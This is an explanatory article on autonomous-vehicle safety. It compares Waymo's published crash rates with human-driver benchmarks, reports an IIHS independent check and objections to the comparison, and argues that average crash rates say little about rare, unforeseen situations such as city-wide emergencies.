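For example, a safety case might assume that a car misjudges a towed vehicle no more than once in ten million miles. If the fleet records five such misjudgements in its first ten million miles, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, since if it were true, five or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time. Engineers can learn this without waiting for a crash, but the car has to detect its own misjudgements, perhaps by comparing its prediction with what the other vehicle did a second later.

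### Waymo's crash rates

A fleet's crash rate includes the effects of every situation its cars met, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Waymo publishes by far the most detailed figures. Its data to June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
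|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the table are based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, with the human rates taken as exact. The first interval is wide because it is based on only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

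Waymo's researchers take the human rates from police reports and adjust them to the parts of each city where its cars drive. They published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. They also assume that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raise the human injury rate to account for them. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

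Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. From companies' federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, they removed duplicates, incidents that weren't real crashes, and crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 of the remaining crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

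The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but for injury crashes only, over a longer period and against a different human benchmark.

The check was not completely independent, because it used mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

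Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which bodily injury claims were 90% lower for its cars than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The crash types also count against the objection. Waymo's largest reduction was at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes, the type that emergency braking mainly addresses, fell by only 48%.

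### Safer on average

Waymo argues that its crash rate would be higher if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people handle, such as a pedestrian suddenly appearing from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. It says such situations occur regularly at its scale. The argument is sound for situations like these, but they are common enough for any developer to prepare for, and they largely determine the average crash rate.

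An invented breakdown of the injury rates shows how little the average reveals about everything else:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| In familiar situations | 3.75 | 0.60 |
| In situations nobody foresaw | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| **Total** | **3.77** | **0.67** |

The rows above the totals are hypothetical, but the totals are real. In this example, the fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but in unforeseen situations it is three and a half times as dangerous as they are. People cause many crashes by speeding, drinking or looking at a phone, and a computer that does none of these can be much safer overall without being any better at interpreting a strange scene. Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo calculates it avoided were at intersections.

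The average injury crash rate limits how much harm unforeseen situations can have caused so far. Even if all of Waymo's injury crashes had happened in such situations, their rate would have been 0.67 per million miles, far below the total rate for human drivers. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an average driver for an ordinary trip in Phoenix can reasonably rely on that comparison, however the cars handle rare situations.

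But crash rates omit failures that hurt nobody. A car that drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane without hitting anything adds miles to the record but no crash. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive on freeways, where the lane closures caused trouble. Koopman made a similar point in Infobae about safety dashboards in general, which he thinks can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and traffic jams.

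In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a net reduction in harm as a starting point. He and Widen have proposed that companies should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person, even if total harm falls. Waymo's figures show 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, which is reassuring about the first condition, at least for pedestrians. The figures don't show whether Waymo meets the second, because most negligent acts don't end in a crash.

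The largest gap in the record is emergencies that affect a whole city. If a severe earthquake strikes a city about once in 50 years, a fleet that has operated there for five years has about a 10% chance of having experienced one, whether it drove one million miles or 100 million. Adding cars doesn't raise that chance, but it does increase the number of cars that could all make the same mistake when an earthquake comes.
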